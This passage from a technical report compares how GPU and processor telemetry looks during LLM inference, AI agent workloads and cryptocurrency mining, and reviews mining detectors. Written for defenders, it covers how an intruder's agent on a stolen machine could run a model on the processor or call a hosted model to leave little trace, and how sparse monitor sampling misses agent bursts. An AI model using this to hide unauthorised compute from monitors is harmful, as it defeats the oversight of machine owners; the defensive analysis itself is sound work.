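*LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) reports 63% of memory bandwidth for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an RTX 3090, but this figure is less directly comparable because it is based on classified texts rather than tokens. *RUBATO* assumes 75% for its practical estimates, which looks reasonable given these results. The results also support Basu's unmeasured estimate that inference uses 60 to 80%.

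### What the counters show in each phase

The utilization figure from nvidia-smi should be close to 100% in both phases, because one kernel follows another with only short gaps. The more detailed counters differ much more between phases. Park and colleagues profiled Llama 3.1 70B on four A100s, and the table gives their figures for the kernel that prepares the inputs to attention. The figures from Wang and colleagues are for Llama 3 8B, and cover the feed-forward network, which holds most of the weights, and stalls, when the card's threads can't proceed. The clock speeds come from *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) and were measured on an H200, the H100's successor.

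| Measurement | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix-unit use (Park and colleagues) | Up to 93% | Up to 36% |
| Memory-bandwidth use (Park and colleagues) | Up to 19% | Up to 64% |
| Operations per byte (Wang and colleagues) | About 95 | About 8 |
| Stalls due to busy arithmetic units (Wang and colleagues) | About 37% | 3 to 4% |
| Clock speed during matrix work (*The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*) | 1.5 to 1.6 GHz | About 1.83 GHz |

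A card serving a model switches between two different load profiles. In prefill it resembles a card mining Pearl, with busy matrix units and relatively light memory traffic. In decode its memory readings are closer to those of an Ethash miner, which also occupies gigabytes of memory and reads them continuously. But decode still uses the matrix units to some extent, while Ethash mining doesn't need them.

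The decode figures depend on how many requests the card handles together. One request at 16 bits should require about one operation per byte, and Wang and colleagues probably measured 8 because their chat test submitted 16 prompts as a batch. Park and colleagues tested both single requests and batches of 32, but report only the highest values across the two. An agent working alone would probably use the matrix units less than the table suggests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found in *WattsOnAI* that matrix-unit activity was often low during decode with Llama 2 7B.

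These profiler readings aren't identical to the ones monitoring software collects, so it's hard to predict how KempnerPulse would label decode. Its "memory-bound" rule requires compute units to be active less than half the time. In Wang and colleagues' small-batch tests, the feed-forward part of a conventional model used about 42% of compute capacity during decode, which would just meet that condition if KempnerPulse's reading were similar. With larger batches the figure rose to 76.5%, and the same program would no longer count as memory-bound.

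Changing the clock speed of the compute units should make little difference to decode speed, because the card is waiting for memory. Maliakel, Ilager and Brandic (2025), in *Characterizing LLM Inference Energy-Performance Tradeoffs across Workloads and GPU Scaling*, tested this with five models on an RTX PRO 6000. Lowering the clock setting from 2,842 to 180 MHz changed decode time by about 1% at most and cut energy use by an average of 42%. A card can therefore show quite different power readings at the same decode speed, depending on how its owner has configured it.

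The size of the effect is hard to believe, however. A compute-bound prefill should take about 16 times as long at a sixteenth of the clock speed, but in these tests prefill slowed by only 7 to 26% on average. The prompts were short, averaging 13 to 339 tokens, so memory may have limited many of them at full speed. At such a low clock speed, though, arithmetic should have become the limit even for short prompts. The card may not have held the 180 MHz setting. The H200 measurements agree with the more modest claim that decode is less sensitive to clock speed than prefill.

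### Mixture-of-experts models

Many recent models don't use all their weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model splits each feed-forward network into many smaller ones, called experts, and a component called a router picks a few of them for each token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains an early example, Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion per token. All 47 billion have to stay in memory because the next token may need different experts.

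Unlike a conventional model, this kind of model uses only some of its parameters for each token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory it occupies, while the number used per token limits its decode speed. A.X K2 uses 33 billion of its 688 billion parameters for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, it occupies 344 GB but reads only about 16.5 GB per token, less than half as much as the 70-billion-parameter model.

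The difference matters even more on ordinary processors. For each token, the 31.75-billion-parameter model picks 6 of the 128 experts in each of its 23 expert layers, adds one expert that every token shares, and uses 3.31 billion parameters in total. At 4 bits it reads about 1.7 GB per token, so a processor with 50 GB a second of memory bandwidth could in theory generate about 30 tokens a second, compared with 1.4 for the 70-billion-parameter model. A defender therefore can't assume that a machine without a graphics card is too slow to run a useful model.

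The speed limit overestimates the real speed of mixture-of-experts models by more than it does for conventional ones. Wang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model of about the same total size that uses roughly a tenth as many parameters per token. The mixture-of-experts model decoded only 2.4 times as fast. Routing and related work took 19 to 28% of its decode time, and the experts' matrices were too small to use the hardware efficiently.

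Reading fewer bytes per token doesn't necessarily lower measured bandwidth use, because the card moves on to the next token sooner. In the same comparison, the expert layers used more than 80% of memory bandwidth and 28 to 34% of compute capacity with small batches. By these two measures, a mixture-of-experts model is more clearly memory-bound than a conventional model.

### Power in prefill and decode

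Since prefill keeps the matrix units busy and decode mostly doesn't, prefill should draw more power. Huang and colleagues measured this on an A800, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. They took a reading every tenth of a second and inserted a 15-second pause between the phases. In prefill, power peaked nearly 90 watts higher than in decode and fluctuated more, and the card's clock speed was lower and less stable.

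*The xPU-athalon* (2026) also reports lower power draw during decode than during prefill. With Llama 3.1 8B on A100 and H100 cards, decode drew about 50 to 60% of the cards' rated maximum power, while idle cards drew about 20%. Elsewhere, the paper gives 50 to 60% as decode's share of prefill power, which matches the first figure only if prefill reaches the rated maximum. The gap also depends on the hardware, since both phases drew full power on a Cerebras CS-3, a very different kind of AI processor.

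Zhan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not*, reached a different conclusion about small devices. They ran five models that answer questions about images, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, on a laptop with an RTX 3070 and on a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots and similar machines. In one test on the Jetson, a model either described an image or named its main object in one word. Both tasks took 1.8 seconds of prefill, but decode took 18 seconds for the descriptions, which averaged 398 tokens, and only 0.07 seconds for the one-word answers. Average power was nearly the same, at 14.6 watts for the descriptions and 14.8 watts for the one-word answers.

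Part of the disagreement comes from comparing a peak with an average. In a long answer, a brief peak during prefill has little effect on the average. When Wang and colleagues kept the answer at 256 tokens and lengthened the prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens, the total energy the A100 used above idle stayed at about 440 joules. *TokenPowerBench* (2025), which labels power readings by phase, found that prefill's share of the energy grows with longer prompts, so prefill may matter more for a program that reads much more than it writes.

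Averaging can't explain the Jetson result, however, because the one-word answers were almost entirely prefill. The device's power limit is a likelier reason. Zhan and colleagues ran the Jetson in its 15-watt mode, and both readings were just below 15 watts. A device already at its limit during decode can't draw more power during prefill, so it does the extra arithmetic more slowly.

Larger hardware behaves like this too. The H200 in the table had a 600-watt power limit, and its matrix kernels ran at a lower clock speed in prefill than in decode. Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern on a Jetson AGX Orin, a bigger relative of the Orin NX. Clock speed may therefore indicate the change of phase when power doesn't. The explanation remains unproven for the Orin NX, because Zhan and colleagues locked its clocks and recorded no slowdowns from overheating.

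Their explanation is that moving data also takes a lot of power. During decode the memory system works at full capacity, and the power it draws roughly makes up for what the idle arithmetic units save. They back this with a formal proof that average power must be nearly constant, but it depends on the assumption that a card draws about the same power at full arithmetic load as at full memory load. This is the point in dispute, and on the L40S card described earlier, a memory-bound load drew 112 watts less than a compute-bound one.

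The laptop results partly support them. The laptop had no 15-watt limit, and average power for each model varied by less than 5% as the images grew larger. For one of the models, the larger images should have raised prefill from about 5% to about 40% of the running time, if its answers were as long as on the Jetson. A large difference in power between the phases would therefore have shown up in the average. When the card's clock speed was set automatically, power rose by 5 to 25%, depending on the model, but still didn't vary with image size. However, the paper describes the laptop reading as total system power in the main text and as the graphics chip's power in the appendix. If it was total system power, the steady draw of the screen and other parts would have hidden some of the variation.

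Data-centre cards don't always show a gap either. Park and colleagues found that their A100s drew fairly stable power from prefill to decode, even though matrix-unit use fell sharply. Their prompts had only 512 tokens, and they divided the model among four cards. In Ruf and Detyniecki's tests, an A100's prefill power levelled off at about 280 to 310 watts only for prompts longer than 16,384 tokens, so a short prompt may not push a card to its maximum, which would narrow the gap. Batches of 32 would also narrow it by giving the arithmetic units more to do during decode.

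How often a monitor takes readings also affects which phases of a request it records. The 4,096-token prompt in Wang and colleagues' test occupied the A100 for 1.24 seconds, so a monitor polling once a second would probably catch it. The 64-token prompt took less than a twentieth of a second, and the 128-token answer that followed took almost six seconds, so the same monitor would usually record only the decode phase.

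## Is an AI agent's load bursty or steady?

A single request loads a graphics card in a fairly predictable way, but an agent makes many requests with pauses between them. The model writes a call to a tool, such as a shell command or a web search. The agent software runs the tool and adds the output to the conversation. The model then reads the output and writes the next call, and this repeats until it gives a final answer. If only one agent uses the model, the model is idle while the tool runs.

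The share of time in which the model is working is

active share = time generating ÷ (time generating + time waiting)

An agent that generates for 10 seconds and then waits 30 is active 25% of the time. A miner at full speed never has to wait like this, so it is active nearly all the time.

### How long the model waits for its tools

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. In an average step, the model generated for 11.5 seconds and the tools ran for 16.8, so the model was active 41% of the time. The medians were 4.9 seconds of generation and 0.1 seconds of tool time. Most pauses in generation were therefore very short, but the 4% of tool calls that lasted longer than a minute made up 85% of the time spent on tools.

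Those sessions also included people, and waiting for them took 92% of the total time. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that sessions of commercial agents often sat idle for minutes or hours between steps. An unsupervised agent doesn't have to wait for people, but one that takes instructions from a person could leave the card idle for most of the day.

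Other studies put the active share anywhere from under 8% to 98%. Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (*Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, 2026) come closest to studying an agent with an installed model, because they ran Claude Code with Qwen and Gemma models on their own pair of H100s. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (*AgentCgroup*, 2026) also used a local model for some of their coding tasks. Hong (*AgentLens*, 2026) compared ten agent frameworks that all called the same hosted model. *TVCACHE* (2026) covers agents in training, and *IdleSpec* (2026) includes agents that build machine-learning models.

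| Agent's work | Model running | Tools running |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday coding (Zhu and colleagues) | 41% | 59% |
| Five benchmarks, local models (Yuan and colleagues) | 71 to 98% | 2 to 29% |
| Coding tasks, local model, excluding start-up (Zheng and colleagues) | About 65% | 35% |
| Coding tasks, hosted model (Hong) | 47 to 78% | 22 to 43% |
| Terminal tasks (*TVCACHE*) | About 57% | 43% |
| Database queries (*TVCACHE*) | About 93% | 7% |
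| Operating a desktop (Chang and colleagues) | Under 30% | Over 70% |
| Automated research (Chang and colleagues) | About 10% | 90% |
| Building machine-learning models (*IdleSpec*) | Under 8% | Over 92% |

Much of the spread comes from the tools. Reading a file takes milliseconds, while a test suite or a training run can take minutes or hours. But the graphics card isn't always idle during tool time. In the last two rows, the tool may be a training job or a simulation that needs a card. Yuan and colleagues also count a subagent as a tool call, though it uses the same model as the agent that starts it to do part of the job. Zhu and colleagues' tool time includes subagents too, along with some waits for a user's answer. On a card that served both the agent and its subagent, the idle share would be lower than these figures.

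How much of the time the model is active also depends on the speed of the hardware. Suppose that in each step it processes 1,000 new tokens, generates 500 and then waits 17 seconds for a tool, roughly as in the everyday coding sessions. The 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section, running on an H100 at 75% of its decode limit, would take about 7 seconds to process and generate these tokens, so it would be active 29% of the time. With 100,000 tokens of earlier text in the cache, it would take about 14 seconds and be active 45% of the time.

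A 4-billion-parameter model on an ordinary processor is slower despite its small size. If the processor has 50 GB a second of memory bandwidth and performs a trillion operations a second, the model would take about 8 seconds to read the new text and 27 to write its answer, so it would be active for 67% of each cycle. Slower hardware makes the load steadier because the agent spends a smaller share of each cycle waiting for tools. On poor hardware, an intruder's agent would therefore have a load more like a miner's.

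### Many agents on one card

If several agents share a model, one agent's request can fill another's pause. Suppose each is active 25% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all n agents are waiting at once is 0.75^n, so the chance that at least one is generating is

1 − 0.75^n

The model would be busy 90% of the time with 8 agents and 99% with 16. The remaining gaps are short. If waits average 30 seconds and each is equally likely to end at any moment, all 16 agents are waiting at once about every three minutes, for about 2 seconds on average. GPU utilization would then look almost as steady as it does with a miner. If each agent were active 41% of the time, as in the everyday coding sessions, 8 agents would be enough to keep the model busy about 99% of the time.

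Power draw should vary more than utilization. On average, 4 of the 16 agents would be generating at any moment, and the number would be between 2 and 6 about 86% of the time. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) reports that a card's power draw closely follows the number of requests it is handling and jumps whenever a new prompt arrives. Utilization could therefore stay at 100% while power draw rose and fell, whereas a miner's power draw should stay steady because its calculation is constant.

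The independence assumption is also doubtful for agents that work on the same job. An agent that delegates to five subagents stops generating while all five start. If the subagents all wait for the same slow server, the card goes idle. This makes the load more uneven than the formula predicts.

Memory limits how many agents can share a card. An 80 GB card with 35 GB of weights has at most 45 GB left for the KV cache, enough for about 137,000 tokens of the 70-billion-parameter model. Eight agents would get 17,000 tokens each, while the median step in Zhu and colleagues' sessions reused about 119,000 tokens of earlier text. When the cache overflows, the server discards stored results and has to process the same text again. When Yuan and colleagues went from 15 agents to 25 on their two H100s, the share of the prompt text that the server could reuse fell from 99% to 19%, and each agent's writing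 speed fell from 30 tokens a second to 10. Overcrowding makes the load steadier, since every agent spends longer generating, but the operator gets much less work from each one. A group of agents on one stolen card would more likely use a smaller model or keep its conversations short.

In ordinary model serving, sharing doesn't guarantee a steady load either. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) replayed five public traces of real requests on L40S cards running a 13-billion-parameter model. The cards' idle time ranged from 14%, for chat requests to Qwen, to 76%, for coding requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The Azure requests were short, so the cards finished them quickly and then waited for the next. Typical gaps between requests to a card were 4 to 8 seconds.

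Many models receive little traffic. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) accompanies a public trace of 6.12 billion requests to 9,174 models over one year. If the requests were spread evenly, each model would receive one every 47 seconds. A few popular models probably received most of them, leaving the rest idle for much longer between requests.

### A loaded card between requests

While an agent waits for a tool, GPU utilization falls to zero, but the model normally stays in video memory. Reloading 35 GB of weights takes at least five seconds, so unloading them at every pause would slow the agent badly. vLLM has long reserved about 90% of the card's memory by default, or 72 GB on an 80 GB card, regardless of model size. llama.cpp reserves enough for the weights and a conversation of the length the user has chosen. Neither releases this memory between requests.

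An idle card with a program loaded draws more power than an empty one. Vadari (2026), in *The Model Parking Tax*, measured three data-centre cards at 0% utilization, first empty and then with a program loaded but doing nothing. Power rose from 72 to 122 watts on an H100, from 54 to 80 on an A100 and from 36 to 102 on an L40S. It rose because the compute units go to their maximum clock speed, and stay there, as soon as a program opens a working session with the card, called a CUDA context.

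The amount of memory in use made almost no difference to power, which changed by less than 1 watt as Vadari filled up to 72 GB in steps. Memory chips have to refresh all their cells continually, whether or not the cells hold useful data. Raised idle power is therefore evidence that some program has the card open, but the memory reading is needed to tell whether that program has loaded a language model.

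Lei and colleagues found that all six types of card in a university cluster drew more power with an idle program loaded than with none. An L40S drew about 110 watts with the program and 35 without it. When they extended the idle period to 2,048 seconds, about 34 minutes, the power still hadn't dropped. A defender could therefore notice a waiting agent on a card that should be empty, even if the agent did nothing during the check.

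These readings cast further doubt on the mining signature in *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, an L40S drawing 87 watts at 0% utilization and maximum clock speed. Vadari also loaded a 7-billion-parameter language model on an L40S, and the card drew 97 watts at 0% utilization while the model was idle. The open program would have kept the clock at its maximum. A rule that treated this combination as a sign of mining could flag any idle model server.

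A fixed power threshold wouldn't work well across machines. A second A100 in Vadari's tests drew 105 watts with a program loaded, compared with 80 on the first. That 25-watt difference is about as large as the 26-watt rise in the first card's draw when a program opened it. The owner needs a record of what each card draws with no program loaded.

Gaming cards behave somewhat differently. *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (2026) reports that a consumer card running small models drew 12 to 26 watts between prompts and averaged 63 to 130 watts while answering. The paper attributes the differences in idle power to memory occupancy and to whether the software kept the model loaded. Vadari's results suggest that the second explanation matters more, although they come from data-centre cards. Software that unloads a model after a period without requests would also free the video memory,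 so during a long pause a home computer's card might show no sign of the model.

### Four ways to run an agent on a stolen machine

The load on the machine depends on where the model runs. An agent with its own model on the graphics card produces the pattern described so far, with bursts of full utilization, pauses at zero and memory occupied throughout. If many agents share the model, utilization evens out. The agents may run on other machines, and then only the model's load appears on this one.

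A small model can also run on the ordinary processor, leaving the graphics card idle as a Monero miner does. A 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits occupies about 2 GB of system memory, close to the 2,080 MiB that RandomX needs, so memory use alone wouldn't separate the two. But the miner would run continuously, while the agent in the example above would pause for about a third of the time. Those pauses should be easier to see in a processor's power reading than in a graphics card's. Lei and colleagues found that an Intel server processor's power fell as they lengthened the pauses in a test calculation, while an L40S's stayed high.

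An agent that calls a model hosted elsewhere puts the least load on the machine it runs on. Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code with a hosted model on a 24-core computer, and it used an average of 13.2% of one core, or about 0.6% of the whole processor. The agent software used about 185 MB of memory. In Hong's tests of ten frameworks, processor use was close to zero while they waited for the hosted model and rose in short bursts when they ran tools.

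Most of an agent's load comes from the tools it runs. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, most bursts lasted one or two seconds, but memory use for one task briefly reached 4 GB, about 15 times its average. Chang and colleagues recorded a peak of 28 GB when an agent compiled and tested software. A developer who ran the same commands by hand would produce the same peaks, and an agent that only read files and sent messages would produce hardly any.

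In Zheng and colleagues' tests, an agent using a model on a local graphics card averaged 7.6% of one processor core, less than with the hosted model. They sampled the agent's tasks in separate containers, so the figure probably leaves out the model server's own use. They attribute the lower average to processor load coming almost entirely from tools, but elsewhere they say that local inference kept the processor steadily busy between tool calls. These claims can't both be right, and the 7.6% is best read as the processor use of the agent software and its tools.

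| Arrangement | Graphics card | Memory | Ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with its own model | Bursts of full utilization; between them, zero utilization at 26 to 66 W above an empty card | Video memory occupied throughout | Low, with bursts when tools run |
| Many agents sharing a model | Utilization near 100% if there are enough agents; power varies with the number of requests | Video memory occupied throughout, often close to full | Depends on whether the agents' tools run on the same machine |
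| Small model on the processor | Idle | About 2 GB of system memory for a 4-billion-parameter model | Busy about two-thirds of the time in the example above |
| Model hosted elsewhere | Idle | About 185 MB of system memory, plus bursts from tools | About 13% of one core on average |

### What the sampling interval hides

A monitor reveals bursts only if it takes readings often enough. NVIDIA's utilization counter covers at most the last second, so a monitor that polls it once a minute misses at least 59 seconds out of every 60. If an agent is active 25% of the time, each poll has a one-in-four chance of catching it active. The log would contain scattered readings of 100% among zeros, which wouldn't show whether a burst lasted one second or thirty.

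Long averages hide the pattern in the opposite way, by making the load look steady. Over five minutes, the same agent averages about 25% utilization, and successive averages would all be close to that figure. A miner running at reduced speed could produce the same chart.

The interval also has to suit the way pauses cluster. *Idleness is Relative* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied records of coding agents, including a later version of the *TraceLab* collection, and found that short tool calls tend to follow one another. Between 44% and 72% of pauses lasted no more than two seconds, depending on the collection. Runs of steps separated only by these short pauses lasted a median of 17 to 22 seconds, and a long pause usually followed. Pauses of more than two seconds made up 99% of all waiting time.

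A monitor that polled once a second would blur many of the short pauses, but it would record the runs and the long waits between them, which distinguish an agent from a miner. A monitor that polled every 30 seconds, as Vadari did for a cluster of 14 H100s, would miss a 20-second run a third of the time.

Even with a reading every second, the measured idle share depends on how long a pause must last to be counted. In Lei and colleagues' data, cards with a program loaded were idle 24% of the time when counting pauses of at least one second, 19% with a five-second minimum, and 16% with a ten-second minimum. Two defenders could therefore report different idle shares for the same agent because their software used different minimums.

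Some changes are too fast for any of these monitors. In *AI Load Dynamics* (2025), the current into an RTX 4090 running an 8-billion-parameter model jumps from 5–10 amps to 25–30, then drops back within tens of milliseconds. Standard tools may miss such jumps. According to Vadari, Burtscher and colleagues found that nvidia-smi samples power during only about a quarter of the running time. This hardly affects readings of a steady load, but it makes them unreliable for bursts of well under a second.

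The same problem arises on the ordinary processor, where a tool may start and finish between two readings. Hong had to record each new program as the operating system started it, because periodic readings of processor and memory use missed the short-lived ones. On the graphics card, one reading per second shows most of an agent's long waits, and collecting these readings takes few computing resources. Lei and colleagues' software collected them from 756 cards for 31 days, using less than 0.05% of processor time and 20 to 100 MB of storage per server per day.

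## How reliably does hardware telemetry tell mining from inference?

Over a few hours, a miner's load should look quite different from a lone agent's. Most experiments have not tested whether software can tell the two apart from a minute or so of readings. Several compared mining with games, video and scientific programs. The largest experiment recorded both mining and language-model inference but put them in the same class.

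### The experiment that recorded both

Rahman and Tajdari made 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA card, from the laptop RTX 4050 to the data-centre B200, and took the nine standard readings once a second. The card trained a model in 867 runs and used a trained model for inference in 352. Of those 352 runs, 264 used language models, ranging from TinyLlama to DeepSeek-V3. The other 185 runs did not involve machine learning: 65 were scientific computing, 36 cryptocurrency mining, 36 rendering or video processing, 34 idle and 14 miscellaneous.

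Their software cuts each run into overlapping 30-second windows and calculates 166 numbers for each one. Most are simple statistics, such as average power draw or the spread of GPU utilization. Others describe the pattern over time, including how much of the window the card spent idle and how closely each reading resembles those a few seconds earlier. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the window. Each tree puts the numbers through a series of yes-or-no questions, and then the trees vote.

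They trained the forest on four-fifths of the runs and tested it on the rest, rotating the groups until every run had been tested. It classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of the windows in which a card was training a model and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other windows as training.

The forest only had to detect whether a card was training a model. The right answer is no for both mining and language-model inference, so confusing the two would not have lowered its score. These figures therefore don't measure how well it tells them apart.

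The paper's appendix describes a finer version with two stages. The first decides whether the workload is machine learning, and if so, the second decides whether it is training or inference. The first stage should separate mining from inference, but the paper doesn't report its accuracy. Even an overall accuracy figure wouldn't show how well it detects mining, because mining made up only 2.6% of the runs. A first stage that classified every mining run as machine learning could still be right about 97% of the time.

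The first stage relies heavily on peak memory use, sustained matrix-unit activity and power draw, although none of the nine counters measures matrix-unit activity. Memory use should be enough to separate an Ethash miner from a large model, which uses far more. A Pearl miner and a small model would be harder to separate, because both occupy a few gigabytes and use the matrix units. The paper doesn't name the coins in its 36 mining runs, so it's unclear whether the data include this case.

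The 1,404 runs were also short, averaging less than three minutes each (about 65 hours in total), so the classifier couldn't use the miner's most distinctive feature, a load that continues unchanged for days. Rahman and Tajdari also list serving many users at once among the workloads they didn't test. A language model's utilization is steadiest and most like a miner's under that workload.

The classifier was fairly accurate on ordinary workloads that weren't in its training data. When Rahman and Tajdari left one workload out of training and tested on it, accuracy averaged 97.6%. When someone disguises a workload, accuracy falls, to between 43% and 87% for the hardest unfamiliar cases.

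Accuracy could fall further when the hardware changed. A classifier trained on a single gaming card was often right less than half the time on data-centre cards. A classifier trained on eight of the nine card models was more than 99% accurate on the ninth. Someone who trains a detector on one gaming PC therefore can't expect it to work on a rented server.

### Detectors built to find miners

Earlier researchers did set out to find miners. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019) uses hardware performance counters, the HPC in its title, to look for them on ordinary processors. These counters record events inside the chip, such as cache misses. *Fingerprinting Anomalous Computation with RNN for GPU-accelerated HPC Machines* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2019) covers supercomputers with graphics cards, and *Detecting Anomalous Computation with RNNs on GPU-Accelerated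 HPC Machines* (Zou, Ge and colleagues, 2020) develops that work further. *MagTracer* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a magnetic sensor on the outside of the computer. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (Tanana, 2024) uses a small decision tree written for Windows PCs.

| Study | Measured | Illicit side | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gangwal and colleagues | 28 processor events, ten times a second | 11 coins | 11 user tasks, one of them machine learning | 99.9 to 100% accuracy with a random forest |
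| Zou and colleagues | GPU power, utilization, memory and driver events | 17 programs, including miners and password crackers | 83 authorized programs, largely scientific benchmarks | Over 95% accuracy |
| Xiao and colleagues | Magnetic field near the computer | 18,998 traces of about a second | 57,820 traces from 80 tasks, 13 of them AI training | 98.6% detected, at most 0.69% false alarms |
| Tanana | GPU load and memory, by process | 10 configurations of one mining program | 5 programs, including a game and two benchmarks | 8 of 10 detected, 1 false alarm in 5 |

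The workloads listed in the comparison groups don't include a running language model. The only machine-learning task in Gangwal and colleagues' set was a random forest, which involves very different calculations from a language model.

Gangwal and colleagues' near-perfect score also came from controlled conditions. They recorded each program separately on two laptops, restarted the machine between recordings and left out the start-up phase. In harder tests, five seconds of data were enough, and accuracy stayed above 99% on a Bitcoin mining program that the classifier hadn't been trained on. But a profile learned on one processor model was useless on another, and Rahman and Tajdari later found much the same with single graphics cards.

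The classifier also identified the coin correctly about 99% of the time, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to each algorithm more than patterns common to all mining. In that experiment, Monero still used an older algorithm, CryptoNight. A defender would need new recordings for its replacement, RandomX, and also for a language model running on the processor.

Zou and colleagues' 95% accuracy needs a similar adjustment. If authorized samples made up the same share of their test data as authorized programs did of their program set, a detector that labelled everything as authorized would be right 83% of the time. They also found that nvidia-smi lost about 30% of its samples on average, and that the losses varied with the program. Their model filled the gaps by interpolation and combined the readings with a record of each kernel's start time and duration, which the nine standard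 counters don't provide.

### Measuring from outside the machine

Power readings taken at the wall socket can also be used to identify programs. In *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures* (2021), Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues measured the mains power of an IBM server 200 times a second while it ran a set of scientific benchmarks. They compared each new stretch of readings with labelled examples and chose the label of the closest matches. The method's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false identifications, was 98% for one version of the benchmarks and 85% for another.

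Köhler and colleagues' data contained no mining or machine learning. They built on work by Copos and Peisert, who used the power draw of whole racks to look for unwanted programs such as miners. Köhler and colleagues report that up to 97% of the identifications made by Copos and Peisert's classifier were correct, and that it found up to 95% of the cases it should have.

Köhler and colleagues left their server's accelerator cards out of the experiment, but a wall meter can track a graphics card's load. Rahman and Tajdari compared wall power with the card's own power reading on a desktop with an RTX 5080. For undisguised work, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for every watt the card reported, on top of a fixed 76 watts for the rest of the computer. But the typical error was 38 watts, which is more than the rise in an A100's power draw when a program opens it.

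Xiao and colleagues' magnetic sensor works on a much finer timescale. A graphics card has room for only a certain number of mining threads at once, so it works through its attempts in batches, and each batch produces a small pulse of current in the power cable. Their example is a GTX 1080 Ti, which has 28 compute units with 65,535 registers each. Registers are the small storage slots that threads use while calculating. A mining thread needs about 80 of them, so each unit has room for 819 threads, or 800 once the card has arranged them in groups of 32. That makes 22,400 attempts per batch. At 33 million attempts a second,

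33,000,000 ÷ 22,400 ≈ 1,473 batches a second

The magnetic field therefore has a peak at about 1,473 Hz. Across 14 cards, predictions of this kind were off by 4.5% on average. The peak was useful because high load alone did not identify mining. Of the 80 ordinary tasks, 36 also used more than 99% of the GPU.

Software that reads NVML once a second can't detect this signal, because detecting a pulse that repeats 1,473 times a second takes about 3,000 readings a second. The sensor's success therefore isn't evidence that standard telemetry can do the same job.

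The sensor also might not separate miners from language models. When Xiao and colleagues removed either the arithmetic or the memory reads from Ethash, the peak disappeared. They concluded that GPU mining stands out because it combines the two. Pearl's matrix multiplication makes relatively light use of memory, so it may not produce the same peak.

Inference might also produce a peak in the same range. Qwen2.5-32B has 64 layers, so at the 22 tokens a second measured on an A100, it runs through about 1,400 layers a second. If each layer caused a pulse in the current, the sensor could pick up a frequency close to a miner's. This is only a calculation, and recordings of real inference might show pulses shaped differently from a miner's.

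### Two detectors that use the standard readings

Tanana's decision tree is the easiest of these detectors to check by hand. In tests on a PC with a 12 GB card, miners kept the GPU at about 92% load, with a deviation below 3.1 percentage points, and occupied at least 96% of the video memory. Most legitimate programs had a deviation of at least 4.7 points. The only false alarm came from PassMark, a benchmark that loads the card as heavily and steadily as a miner does. The detector missed two miners that disguised their load.

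With so few programs, the rates are very uncertain. One false alarm in five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%, and eight detections in ten with a true rate from 44% to 97%. (These are 95% confidence intervals.)

The memory threshold also wouldn't carry over to other machines. A miner with Ethereum Classic's 4,280 MB table would fill only about 5% of an 80 GB card. A language model that serves many agents could easily meet all three conditions of steady load, high utilization and a nearly full card. On a large card, the thresholds would therefore flag a busy model server more readily than a miner. Tanana acknowledges that the study doesn't establish whether the detector works when an AI training job is running on the same card.

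Others got better results by combining more readings. According to Tanana, *Overcoming the Pitfalls of HPC-based Cryptojacking Detection in Presence of GPUs* (Pott, Gulmezoglu and Eisenbarth, 2023) showed that processor counters alone are not enough to find GPU miners. Adding the card's fan speed, temperature, power, and memory and GPU utilization raised the detection rate to 99.86%. Tanana objects that fan speed and temperature largely duplicate each other and also depend on the room and the thermal paste.

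NVIDIA's *Anomalous Behavior Profiling with Forest Inference Library (FIL) Example* applies a pre-trained model to nvidia-smi logs to detect mining. It warns that mining workloads "appear similar to other valid workloads" and gives no accuracy figure. NVIDIA's *Morpheus Models* gives AI training as an example of normal work that the detector shouldn't flag, but doesn't mention inference.

The detector classifies each moment in the log separately, so it can't use the steadiness of a miner's load over time to tell mining from inference. Nine of the 18 readings it loads in the example are temperature limits, maximum clock speeds and similar settings that describe the card more than the work. If most of the miners in the training data ran on one type of card, the model could learn to recognize the card instead of the mining.

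### A miner trace that may contain no mining

The other studies lack separate traces of a miner and of inference recorded on the same model of card. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* provides separate traces from the same model of card, but they come from stand-in programs rather than a real miner and real inference.

The inference program was a neural network with two layers of 2,048 by 2,048 weights, which paused for 40 milliseconds between batches. Its 8.4 million weights take up about 34 MB at four bytes each. They fit in the L40S's 48 MB cache, so the card hardly needed its video memory, unlike a card running a language model. The trace shows 0% utilization and less than 90 watts. If each batch took 0.1 milliseconds, the card would be busy about 0.25% of the time, which would round to zero.

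The test software had no mining mode, so the paper's "miner" was its training workload, a program that multiplies 8,192 by 8,192 matrices, run under another label. The program produced 99.7% utilization and 349 watts when labeled "training", but 0% and 87 watts when labeled "miner". The paper attributes the difference to how the card scheduled the work, but scheduling can't explain five minutes of zero readings if any kernel was running.

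A simpler explanation is that the program had opened a session with the card and then did nothing. Vadari's measurements of an idle L40S make it possible to test this:

| L40S at 0% utilization | Power | Compute-unit clock |
|---|---|---|
| No program loaded (Vadari) | 35.6 W | 210 MHz |
| "Miner" trace | 87.2 W | 2,422 MHz on average |
| Session open, no work (Vadari) | 102.1 W | 2,520 MHz |

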